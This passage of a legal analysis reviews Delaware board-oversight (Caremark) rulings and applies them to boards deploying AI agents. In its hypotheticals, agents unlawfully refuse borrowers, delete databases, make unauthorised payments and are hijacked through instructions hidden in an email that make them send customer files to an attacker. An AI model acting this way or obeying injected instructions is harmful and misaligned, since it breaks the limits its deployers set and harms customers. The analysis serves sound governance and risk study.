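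Boeing's board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. According to the complaint, it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. A director who retired in 2011 had observed that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Vice Chancellor Zurn held in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that these facts supported a reporting-system claim. A company that assigns oversight of AI agents to a committee for "technology risk" could have the same problem if the committee spends its time on software budgets.

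After the first crash, the directors no longer needed an internal system to learn of the danger, because widespread press reports about the crash and its causes had reached the board. The minutes showed that the directors discussed the crash but decided against an internal investigation. Zurn therefore let a red-flag claim proceed as well. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) separates the two claims by date, with the missing safety oversight coming before the first crash and the ignored warnings between the first and the second.

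The directors of both Boeing and McDonald's discussed their company's problem and made a decision, but this protected only the McDonald's directors. The difference may be that the McDonald's audit committee acted on the misconduct it had learned about, while Boeing's board decided not to find out what had gone wrong. A board that declines to investigate after hearing that an AI agent caused serious harm would be closer to Boeing's position.

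Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had failed to show that the board was unable to decide fairly whether to sue the officers. The dismissal was not a finding that the officers had done their jobs well. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the court also dismissed a later oversight suit over Boeing in 2026.

### Why Teligent's directors and officers faced different claims

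Teligent made generic drugs in New Jersey and could not sell them without FDA approval. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA sent the company nine letters about its manufacturing and testing, and the problems worsened. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021, six weeks after the last letter.

An administrator appointed by the bankruptcy court then had the company sue its former directors and officers. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the administrator didn't have to show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, and had access to managers' emails. The claims only had to be "reasonably conceivable" to survive dismissal, and McCormick wrote that their survival should be "no surprise". A shareholder relying on the same facts might have found it harder to avoid dismissal.

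Teligent's board had no committee for compliance with FDA rules and no system for receiving reports about it. The minutes of 30 audit committee meetings between 2017 and 2021 did not mention the subject. In November 2017 the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, told the directors about a recent inspection and letter, but they did not set up a reporting system. The following April they renewed their committees' charters unchanged. Some employees told a vice president that they had never seen the manufacturing rules they were supposed to follow. McCormick called this "about as close to an utter failure as it gets" and let the reporting-system claim against the directors proceed.

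The directors argued that they must have been overseeing the company because they knew about some of the letters. McCormick answered that this would show only that managers could inform the board when they wanted to, which had not been enough in the Blue Bell case.

The red-flag claim against the directors failed for much the same reason. The managers had decided what the board heard and how serious it sounded. Before a board meeting in September 2016, Grenfell-Gardner suggested a slide about that month's FDA inspection. The chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, advised against one and wrote that "we need to be aligned on what we say". Neither the slides nor the minutes mentioned the inspection. When Grenfell-Gardner told the board about a later inspection, in November 2017, he said he expected no harm to future approvals. McCormick concluded that the directors did not seem to have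 understood how serious the problem was.

Judges had better evidence of what directors knew in the cases where red-flag claims survived. Clovis's board received detailed reports, and Boeing's directors could not have missed news of the crash. AmerisourceBergen had disclosed its warnings, a former employee's lawsuit and a government subpoena, in its public filings. Teligent's filings, by contrast, described its plant as compliant.

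McCormick observed that the two kinds of claim can undermine each other when they cover the same events. Strong evidence that a board had no reporting system makes it harder to show that warnings reached the board. Boeing's directors faced both claims because they learned of the first crash even though they had no reporting system.

Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson, by contrast, knew about the letters. McCormick found it reasonably conceivable that they had failed to pass the warnings on, so the red-flag claim against them survived. She dismissed the claim against the finance chief, Damian Finio, because the complaint did not explain how his alleged silence about payments to a consultant had harmed the company.

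She also dismissed a claim that the officers had been grossly negligent, because it was in substance an oversight claim and therefore required bad faith. The ruling narrows what had looked like an easier way to sue executives. A gross negligence claim over an AI agent would probably have to concern something the officer did, such as deploying the agent untested, rather than just a failure to supervise it.

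Managers who run AI agents will often write the board's reports about them. If the lender's head of AI tells the directors that the hardship agent's errors are "within expectations", the directors may have a good defense to a red-flag claim. They could still face a reporting-system claim if they let that one person decide what the board heard.

The Teligent case may become the next oversight trial. In June 2026 the remaining defendants asked permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the administrator's own documents showed they had not "utterly" failed. McCormick (2026), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, let them do so only on their argument that part of the claim was brought too late. She noted that disputes about motive or intention are ordinarily unsuitable for decision without a trial. Because bad faith depends on intention, directors who fail to get an oversight claim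 dismissed may struggle to end it before trial unless they settle.

### Sexual misconduct at eXp

McCormick's next major oversight ruling was the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford* (January 2026), which concerned eXp World Holdings, a global real estate brokerage. The pension fund, an eXp shareholder, alleged that eXp's founder, Glenn Sanford, had helped conceal rapes and sexual assaults by the company's top salespeople.

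According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support …* (2026), the complaint alleged that the chief executive knew of credible reports, kept them from the board and retained the accused because they generated high revenue. McCormick found it reasonably conceivable that he had put his own pay and shareholdings ahead of the company's legal obligations, which would be worse than neglecting his oversight duties. She also let claims proceed against other directors and officers for failing to respond in good faith to the warnings they had. Akin Gump reads the ruling as a warning that superficial responses may not be enough.

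The Court of Chancery had taken a similar approach in *Brewer v. Turner*, a case about a bank's overdraft practices. The bank's former deputy general counsel had written to the board in November 2019 alleging that the practices broke federal rules. The directors took some action, but the National Law Review reports that the court still found their response could amount to bad faith. This is hard to reconcile with Laster's statement in the McDonald's case that even a grossly negligent response defeats a red-flag claim, unless the response must be a real attempt to address the problem. If an AI agent keeps breaking the law, a board that commissions a review but leaves the agent unchanged might not meet that standard.

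In 2023, Laster allowed an oversight claim over sexual misconduct against the head of human resources at McDonald's. The eXp ruling extended the theory to members of a board. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2026), the law firm that represented the pension fund, believes eXp was the first Court of Chancery ruling to uphold such claims, but that seems too strong given the McDonald's ruling.

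### Gaps that recur

The table lists weaknesses that plaintiffs alleged in more than one of these complaints. No court has found after a trial that they amounted to bad faith. Clovis avoided the first four weaknesses by having a responsible committee and regular reports to the board, but its directors still faced a claim based on the fifth.

| Gap | Companies | What the plaintiffs alleged |
|---|---|---|
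| No responsible committee | Blue Bell, Boeing, Teligent | No board committee was in charge of food safety, aircraft safety or compliance with drug regulations. |
| No regular agenda item | Blue Bell, Boeing, Teligent | Blue Bell's board had no process for discussing food safety. The audit committees at Boeing and Teligent did not discuss aircraft safety or FDA rules. |
| No rule for when managers must report | Blue Bell, Teligent | Managers chose whether to tell the board about a problem, and when. |
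| Bad news stopped below the board | Blue Bell, Teligent, eXp | Managers did not pass on listeria reports, the 2016 FDA inspection or reports of sexual assault. |
| The board had a warning but did not respond adequately | Clovis, Boeing, AmerisourceBergen, eXp | Directors accepted unconfirmed trial results, declined to investigate a crash, or failed to act on reports of crime or misconduct. |
| Public statements were rosier than internal information | Clovis, Teligent | Clovis published inflated response rates, and Teligent described its plant as compliant. |

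## When have courts found a board's oversight adequate despite a disaster?

Delaware judges have dismissed oversight suits after serious disasters when the board received regular reports about the risk and the company was responding to the problems they identified, even if the response did not work. A dismissal means only that the shareholders failed to allege bad faith. Boeing is the best example because the same judge ruled on its board twice, in 2021 and in 2026, after the company had rebuilt its safety reporting.

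### Boeing's missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the plug's four bolts were missing. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing's workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, and nobody inspected the work or recorded that anything had been removed.

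The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft, capped production of the 737 MAX and, after an audit, alleged 97 breaches of its requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement that had spared it prosecution over the two earlier crashes. In a new 2025 agreement, Boeing promised another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families.

On August 13, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the whole case that three public pension funds had brought against Boeing's directors and officers (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court but sat in the Court of Chancery for this case. In 2021 she had let the suit over the crashes proceed, partly because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety.

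### What Boeing built after 2021

Boeing's directors settled the earlier suit for a $237.5 million payment to the company and a set of reforms. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering, aviation and safety. A new internal safety organisation reported to the committee and to the chief engineer. Boeing also separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

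The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks, although at least three of those meetings came in the week after the accident. Managers gave it a risk register that tracked known safety and quality problems, with measurements and planned remedies. They also reported on recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft. Boeing aimed to tell the board or the committee about significant incidents within 24 hours of learning of them, or as soon as practicable. Other reports covered the channel for employees to raise safety concerns, and matters that needed special attention, such as how much work the factories had to redo.

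A separate audit committee monitored compliance with FAA rules and the Justice Department agreement, and received an annual report on the main compliance risks. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Boeing had filled the gaps that led Zurn to let the first suit proceed. The shareholders in the second suit argued that the directors had ignored what they learned from the reporting system, not that the system was missing.

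### Seven topics, but no red flags

The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports from a three-year period and argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risk was a red flag. The reports fell into seven topics, and Zurn rejected the argument on all seven.

| Topic | What the board heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Boeing had many inexperienced workers after the pandemic. | This was a business risk and not a sign of illegality. |
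| Supplier defects | Spirit was delivering flawed fuselages that Boeing had to repair. | This was a business risk. |
| Repairs and late work | Workers were redoing faulty jobs and doing others out of sequence. | This was a business risk. |
| Debris left in aircraft | The amount exceeded Boeing's own control limit. | The shareholders alleged no link to the door plug. |
| Tools and parts | Tool inventories were poorly controlled, and some unapproved parts had been installed. | The shareholders alleged no link to the door plug. |
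| Pressure on certification staff | Employees who did certification work for the FAA alleged interference and retaliation. | The shareholders alleged no link to the door plug. |
| Record-keeping | Workers wrongly stamped jobs as complete, and the FAA had sent formal notices. | Managers were working on the stamping, and nothing showed that directors knew what the notices were about. |

The accident involved four of these topics: an inexperienced crew, a supplier's defect, a repair job and a missing record. Zurn treated the first three as ordinary hazards of building aircraft, which directors have wide discretion to manage. Record-keeping is harder to treat as an ordinary hazard because FAA rules require a record when workers remove a part.

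The annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said these concerned removal records. Zurn replied that the shareholders had inferred this later from the wording of Boeing's 2024 plea agreement, and had not shown that the directors knew it at the time. The directors were therefore safer because the reports did not explain the notices. The shareholders might have done better to argue that the board should have had a system for learning what its regulator was complaining about, though even that argument would only have been that the system should have been better.

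The directors had plenty of detail about stamping. During 2022 managers analysed the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified the work instructions. But the 2023 report described the problem as "steady" since 2021 and acknowledged that these efforts had "not yet" brought meaningful improvement. Managers now blamed much of the problem on employees' confusion and had increased training again. In Zurn's view, managers were "iteratively addressing" the risk and the board did not need to step in.

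Suppose the hypothetical lender's managers tell the board three years in a row that the hardship agent is still wrongly refusing some borrowers, and each year describe new tests and instructions for the agent. Under the reasoning in *Boeing*, the directors would have a good argument that they were not acting in bad faith. But they could not be certain of winning, because in *Brewer v. Turner*, the bank overdraft case, the court let the claim proceed even though the directors had taken some action.

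The shareholders also argued, in Zurn's view half-heartedly, that the directors had approved production targets they knew Boeing could not meet safely or legally. This was a Massey claim, and it failed because the shareholders did not allege that the targets broke any law. Boeing had also delayed the targets when problems arose. In April 2022 it planned to reach a rate of 38 of the planes a month by the end of that year, but by December it had moved the date to mid-2023.

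A federal court in Virginia has refused to dismiss claims that the directors misled investors about Boeing's safety oversight. Zurn held that the ruling did not help the oversight suit, because whether directors misled investors about their oversight is a separate question from whether they carried it out in good faith.

### The fear of punishing candid reports

Zurn worried that the shareholders' theory would turn Boeing's extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every frank report could later support a claim, directors would have reason to ask for fewer reports and managers to leave out bad news. She agreed with the defendants' brief that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A red flag has to show clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. She saw at most yellow flags in Boeing's reports.

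Zurn went through the topics and asked what the directors would have learned from each. However much paper a board collects, one clear and specific warning could still support a claim, as the word "unconfirmed" did in the case about Clovis's drug trial. But a long run of mild warnings doesn't seem to add up to a serious one.

### How poor can a reporting system be?

General Motors (GM) had a much weaker system than Boeing's, and its directors also won. In some GM cars, a slight bump to the key could turn off the ignition, cut power to the steering and brakes, and stop the airbags from inflating. GM recalled about 13 million vehicles over ignition switch problems in 2014. By the time shareholders sued, its compensation fund had approved 23 death claims. Engineers and company lawyers had known of the defect for years, but the board first heard of it in February 2014.

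According to an investigation that GM's board commissioned, no single committee was responsible for vehicle safety, and nobody had to report serious defects to the directors. The legal department could settle a case for up to $5 million without telling the general counsel. In 2013 an outside law firm warned that the jury in one case would almost certainly find the ignition switch unreasonably dangerous, and the department settled that case for exactly $5 million.

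Glasscock (2015) dismissed the shareholder suit against GM's directors in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*. Board committees had reviewed a list of the company's top 25 risks, which included product quality, and directors had received presentations on quality and safety. The shareholders complained that GM should have had a better system, but the legal test was only whether it had one. Glasscock accepted that the facts might show negligence and perhaps "an overly bureaucratic system of 'information silos'", but not bad faith.

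The GM ruling is hard to reconcile with the Blue Bell ruling four years later. At both companies, no committee was in charge of safety, and staff could keep a deadly problem from the board. The best distinction is that GM's directors regularly saw some information about quality and safety, while Blue Bell's minutes allegedly contained nothing about the listeria reports. Delaware judges still cite the GM case, but a board today would be unwise to rely on GM's example.

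McCormick addressed the quality of a reporting system more directly in a case about Plug Power, which makes hydrogen fuel cells. Between 2018 and 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent the company five letters questioning how it presented its finances. Plug Power then had to correct more than two years of accounts. Shareholders obtained the board's records and found little mention of the letters in the minutes.

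McCormick (2025), in *In re Plug Power Inc. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, wrote that a court must look for "some indicia of effectiveness", not just the existence of a system. A board that acts only for show has not made a good-faith effort. Plug Power's directors passed this test easily. The audit committee had received reports about the letters, and the company had promptly answered at least the first four, so McCormick concluded that the system "worked to some degree". The shareholders had also failed to explain how the board's handling of the letters caused any harm.

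Thin minutes alone do not prove bad faith. McCormick added that a complete absence of discussion might prove it if the risk were more severe. She also described the oversight claim as an afterthought to other litigation. A lender whose minutes barely mention its hardship agent could not count on the same result if the agent had broken the law on a large scale.

### Walgreens and the five-pen default

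The Walgreens case is the closest of these to a failure by an AI agent, because an automated setting helped cause the loss. Insulin pens came in boxes of five, and the pharmacy chain's software did not let pharmacists dispense fewer, even when a prescription was for less. Government health programmes limit how many days' supply they pay for at once, and they rejected some of the claims. Pharmacists then allegedly resubmitted those claims for the same five pens but changed the stated days' supply. The software applied the changed figure to later refills.

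Suppose five pens would last a patient 50 days and the programme's limit was 30 days. The pharmacist enters 30, and the software prompts the patient to collect more insulin while 20 days' supply remains. The programme pays for insulin the patient does not yet need, and does so again at the next refill. Walgreens admitted that the false figures had also stopped the software from properly warning pharmacists about premature refills. It settled with the Justice Department for $209.2 million in January 2019.

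This software was a fixed program, not an AI agent, but a company could easily have the same kind of failure with an agent. A default that looked harmless conflicted with a payment rule, employees worked around the conflict, and the system repeated their workaround automatically.

In *Clem v. Skinner*, Will (2024) dismissed the shareholders' claims. The board's audit committee learned in January 2017 that the government was investigating "sales and marketing practices for certain insulin products". It received updates at six meetings between April and October but did not learn what the allegations were until October. Less than six months later, in early April 2018, Walgreens removed the five-pen minimum. Will held that complaints about the timing or success of a fix "necessarily fail". She did not require evidence that the directors had ordered the change themselves.

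She also wrote that "the reporting system worked", because news of the possible problem reached the board. But that news came from a government investigation, and the decision did not depend on whether Walgreens should have tested the setting or noticed for itself that the claims were wrong. By the same standard, the lender's reporting system would have worked if its directors first heard about the hardship agent's unlawful refusals from a regulator's letter that managers passed on.

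The shareholders also pointed to earlier warnings, including a $35 million settlement in 2008 over switching patients from generic to brand-name drugs. Will found these too different, noting that none of the settlements involved insulin pens or the same software. Her mention of the software suggests that an earlier fault in the same program might have been more relevant.

Will considered the billing of a single product "well beneath the board's typical purview" at a company with more than 8,000 stores. It would be harder to say that of an agent that decides every hardship request at a lender. How much a board must do also depends on the size of the risk. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a 2024 case about the shoe company Skechers, where a board committee asked managers for a policy on executives' personal use of company planes and never got one. The directors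 won because the problem was small and contained. If the risk is large enough, doing nothing could itself suggest bad faith.

### Should judges ask whether oversight worked?

In these cases, the judges examined whether the board had a reporting system and whether the company responded to problems that reached the directors. They did not decide whether the system was good at finding problems or whether the response reduced the danger.

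The main reason for this restraint is the risk of hindsight bias. After a door plug blows off, every earlier report of faulty repairs looks like a warning, but before the accident each was one of hundreds of reports about a complicated factory. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that it is "almost impossible" for a court to determine afterwards whether directors evaluated a business risk properly. Judges in the Court of Chancery are experts in corporate law, not in aircraft assembly or pharmacy software, and they leave directors free to design an oversight system that suits the company. Good practice for AI agents is less settled and changes quickly, so a judge could easily penalise a board for failing to use a test that nobody recommended at the time.

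Will also objected that reflexive suits after every investigation or large settlement drain money from the companies they are meant to help.

These arguments are weaker when the directors' own papers show that a remedy is failing. Boeing's board learned before the accident that two years of work on stamping had produced no meaningful improvement, so a judge would not need hindsight to ask what the directors did with that information. A judge could also sometimes rely on other people's engineering analysis. The NTSB had already studied Boeing's safety management system, which produced many of the board's reports. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not proactively identify and reduce risks. That finding does not prove that any director acted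 in bad faith, but it shows how far a board can satisfy the law while relying on reports from a system that isn't working.

Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the Boeing shareholders' theory that a company which misbehaves, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn recounted Boeing's history but did not apply a stricter standard because of it. If anything, the history helped the directors, since the reforms had created the committee and the reports that showed the board was trying. A law firm writing in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* considered the ruling narrower than other recent ones.

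Corporate lawyers mostly welcomed the Boeing decision. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) called it particularly significant at a time when other states were trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware was not friendly enough to directors. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) called it a roadmap for boards and advised them to assign responsibility for major risks, escalate and fix problems effectively, and document their work as they do it. Nelles, Traps and colleagues also stressed the value of detailed records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, whose defense had benefited from such records.

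Courts could ask somewhat more of boards without judging the technology themselves. When reports show the same legal problem continuing year after year, a judge could look for signs that the directors asked why the remedy had failed, set a deadline or demanded a different approach. McCormick's search for "some indicia of effectiveness" allows this inquiry. The lender's board would need to be able to show what it did when the third annual report on the hardship agent looked much like the first.

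## Does the duty cover AI agent failures that break no law?

The duty probably does not cover these failures, except in an extreme case. Delaware judges have tied oversight liability to violations of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, and have refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business losses. If an AI agent ruined a company without breaking any law, for example by deleting its data, shareholders would have a much weaker claim than if the agent had treated customers illegally.

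### Why judges treat business risk differently

Citigroup lost heavily when the market for subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) collapsed. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the bank's exposure. They pointed to years of warnings, including falling house prices, a sharp rise in foreclosures from 2006, and losses at rival banks. A board committee responsible for risk had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007.

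In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Chancellor William Chandler reasoned that banks earn their returns by taking risks, and that a huge loss can follow from a sound decision as well as a foolish one, so a judge looking back cannot reliably tell bad luck from bad judgement. Directors may take business risks but may not let employees commit fraud, so a court can expect them to watch for fraud. The warnings the shareholders cited were all about the mortgage market, and none suggested wrongdoing inside Citigroup.

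Chandler gave no weight to some directors' financial expertise. Expertise counted against Clovis's directors because it helped show what they understood about their own drug trial, but it does not make a director liable for failing to predict a loss.

A reasonable objection to this distinction is that a board that never asks about a serious risk has made no business decision for a court to respect, and that the bad-faith requirement already protects directors who make honest mistakes. Chandler answered that after any bad outcome, somebody can find signs that the decision was wrong. If those signs were enough, every large loss could lead to a suit.

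He still allowed that shareholders might succeed "under some set of facts", and wrote that directors act in bad faith if they consciously disregard an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. Gentile and Christensen (2009), whose law firm acted for the defendants, concluded that the court had recognised a duty to oversee business risk but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce.

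### B. Riley and the fraud at another company

Vice Chancellor Will stated the rule more strictly in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Marchner v. Riley* (2026). B. Riley, a financial services company, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a buyout of Franchise Group, whose head, Brian Kahn, was a friend of B. Riley's founder. A few months later, press reports linked Kahn to a fraud at the investment firm Prophecy. Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

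The shareholder argued that B. Riley's board had ignored falling financial projections, downgrades of Franchise Group's debt and risky loans to Kahn. Will replied that an oversight claim requires directors to have consciously disregarded evidence of "non-compliance with positive law within the corporation". The worries about credit and valuation concerned business risks. The alleged fraud took place at Prophecy, a separate company that B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor. When evidence of the fraud emerged, the board also hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate B. Riley's own involvement.

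The words "within the corporation" matter when a company buys an agent from someone else. The hypothetical lender's directors would have no general duty to check whether their software supplier obeys the law, such as when it collects training data. But when the agent illegally turns away the lender's borrowers, the violation happens inside the lender, even though the supplier built the agent.

Will also rejected the argument that the directors "should have" noticed the warnings, because bad faith requires actual knowledge. This is a problem for Blycha and colleagues, who argue, mainly from negligence law, that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put harm of this kind within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". They also argue that no responsible director could authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. In Delaware, proof that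 directors ought to have known would show only carelessness.

### Marriott's stolen guest records

Suits over data breaches are the nearest precedents for AI agent failures because they also concern complicated technology that directors rarely understand in detail. The hotel group Marriott bought its rival Starwood for $13 billion in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. Marriott discovered them in September 2018 and announced in November that they had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

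The board had ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk in 2016 but ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. In February 2017 it learned that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the card industry's security standard, encrypt card data from end to end, or use tokenization, which replaces sensitive data with meaningless symbols. The head of information technology said work on tokenization would begin immediately. The full board received its next update on cybersecurity a year later.

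In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim. The board clearly had a reporting system, with regular briefings, annual risk assessments and outside consultants. She thought that, with hindsight, the repairs had probably been too slow, but slow repairs do not show bad faith.

The shareholder's larger problem was finding a law that the directors knew Marriott was breaking. Card companies impose the card industry's standard by contract, so failing to meet it does not violate positive law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act requires companies to take reasonable care of data, but nothing showed that the directors knew Marriott was violating it. A federal court had let customers sue Marriott under state laws that require prompt notice of a breach. Will held that this did not help the shareholder,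 because the customers had not sued the directors and the shareholder had not alleged that the directors knew about those laws.

In 2020 the British data regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million over the attack, finding that it had broken European data protection law. The fine was not enough to support the shareholder's claim. Will noted that the shareholder had no specific facts suggesting that the board had knowingly allowed the violation. She did not object that the law was foreign, which suggests that a European statute could support a Delaware claim if the directors knew the company was breaking it.

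This part of her reasoning could make a board safer from a red-flag claim when nobody explains the law to it, because directors would be liable only for ignoring violations they know about. The reporting-system claim is supposed to remove that advantage. A lender's board that has never asked which laws its hardship agent must follow would be exposed to that claim.

### One briefing at SolarWinds

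SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Hackers, allegedly Russian, hid malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, may have installed it. The company discovered the attack in December 2020, and its share price fell by almost 40%.

SolarWinds's directors had done much less than Marriott's. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's IPO and the attack. One committee received a briefing in February 2019 and planned a follow-up but never held it. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until late 2019, but nobody had told the board.

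In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery still dismissed the suit. Two working committees were responsible for cyber risk, and one had discussed it. He called their performance "far from ideal" but saw no sign that anyone had deliberately neglected the job. The shareholders also identified no law that the company had broken. The SEC had issued guidance on telling investors about cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither was a binding rule on preventing attacks.

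The reporting-system claim against Teligent's directors, by contrast, survived. A single briefing might explain some of the difference, but the legal setting probably explains more. Teligent had to obey the FDA, whereas no statute specified how SolarWinds had to secure its software. Glasscock wrote that a missing control is especially weak evidence of bad faith when positive law doesn't cover the risk.

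### What the data-breach cases left open

Both judges treated cybersecurity as a board responsibility. Will described it as increasingly "a central compliance risk deserving of board level monitoring" in many industries. Glasscock went further for companies like SolarWinds, writing that "cybersecurity, for online service providers, is mission critical". The directors still won, so directors are not liable for a failure just because the risk was mission critical.

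Glasscock did not decide whether directors can ever be liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk, or whether a crime by outsiders can be connected closely enough to the board to make directors liable. On the first question, he knew of no Delaware case imposing such liability, but he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which it would be right. On the second, Will had pointed out that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator", and Glasscock viewed SolarWinds the same way. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in one paragraph, for the reasons he had given, and answered neither question.

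### Four ways an agent can fail

Under these cases, whether an agent's failure broke the law matters more than how large the failure was, so a $5 million violation may support a stronger claim against directors than a $500 million accident that broke no law.

| Failure | What it usually is | What could make it law-breaking by the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent unlawfully refuses a customer | Law-breaking by the company | The refusal itself breaks the law. |
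| The agent deletes a database | A business loss | The law required the company to keep or protect the data. |
| The agent makes an unauthorised payment | A business loss | The payment broke sanctions or bribery law, or the company lacked accounting controls that the law required. |
| An outsider hijacks the agent | A crime by a third party | The company lacked security that the law required, or illegally delayed reporting the breach. |

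**Unlawful decisions about customers** fit the doctrine best. When the lender's hardship agent turns away borrowers who have a legal right to relief, the lender has broken the law, just as if a clerk had turned them away. Some laws require proof that the company acted intentionally, which could be hard to show if no employee knew what the agent was doing, but many consumer protection rules don't require it. The shareholder would still have to prove that the directors themselves acted in bad faith.

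A deleted database is normally a business loss. Suppose an agent that maintains the lender's software mistakes live loan records for old test data and erases them, and the lender spends $30 million rebuilding them. The directors may have been unwise to let an agent delete files without approval, but under *Citigroup* that is a judgement about risk. The same mistake at a hospital could be illegal, because US health privacy rules require hospitals to keep backups of electronic patient records. European data protection law also requires companies to protect personal data against loss.

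It is less clear whether **unauthorised payments** break the law. If the agent pays a fake invoice for $2 million, the lender is only the victim of fraud. If it pays a business under US sanctions, the government can fine the lender without proving that anyone knew the business was sanctioned. Federal securities law also requires public companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that management has authorised transactions. A shareholder could therefore argue that the lender broke this law by letting an agent spend money without effective limits, even if the payment was lawful. One bad payment would not prove that, since the law does not require perfect controls.

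**Hijacking** is possible because agents read material from outsiders and then act. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that mistakes them for its owner's instructions may send the attacker customer files. Glasscock regarded SolarWinds as a victim even though the company's own updates delivered the malicious code to its customers. The lender may therefore be no more to blame than Marriott, although its own agent sent the files. The shareholder would have a stronger claim if the lender had knowingly broken a data-security law before the attack.

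### Which laws could supply the violation?

Will wrote in the Marriott case that as cybersecurity law develops, "corporate governance must evolve." The same should be true of AI. Each new binding rule about agents turns some failures that used to be business losses into violations of positive law.

For now, older laws matter most because they are already in force and apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate and generally requires them to explain why they refused an applicant. Federal employment law forbids discrimination in hiring, and the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Banks must look for and report suspicious transactions, a duty at issue in *Stone v. Ritter*. A bank that gives this work to an agent still has the legal duty, and its board has had years to learn how important it is.

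A few states have added laws specifically about AI. Illinois's law on AI in employment has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the website AI Law Tracker. It amends the state's human rights statute, so an employer whose AI discriminates against job applicants breaks a civil rights law.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect, and on May 14, 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law governs AI used in consequential decisions about people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, but only for businesses that are large enough, or handle enough personal data, to fall under the state's privacy law. As of early December 2026, no company could have broken either set of rules.

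Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time and complained of conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC and two allies wanted stronger rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still told companies to prepare for January.

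The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise does not bind the state or define its terms. Light enforcement would still make shareholder suits less valuable, because a violation that brings no fine or refund may cost the company very little.

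The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers of AI it classifies as high-risk, which includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. A shareholder relying on the Act would therefore first have to show that the duties applied on the date of the failure.

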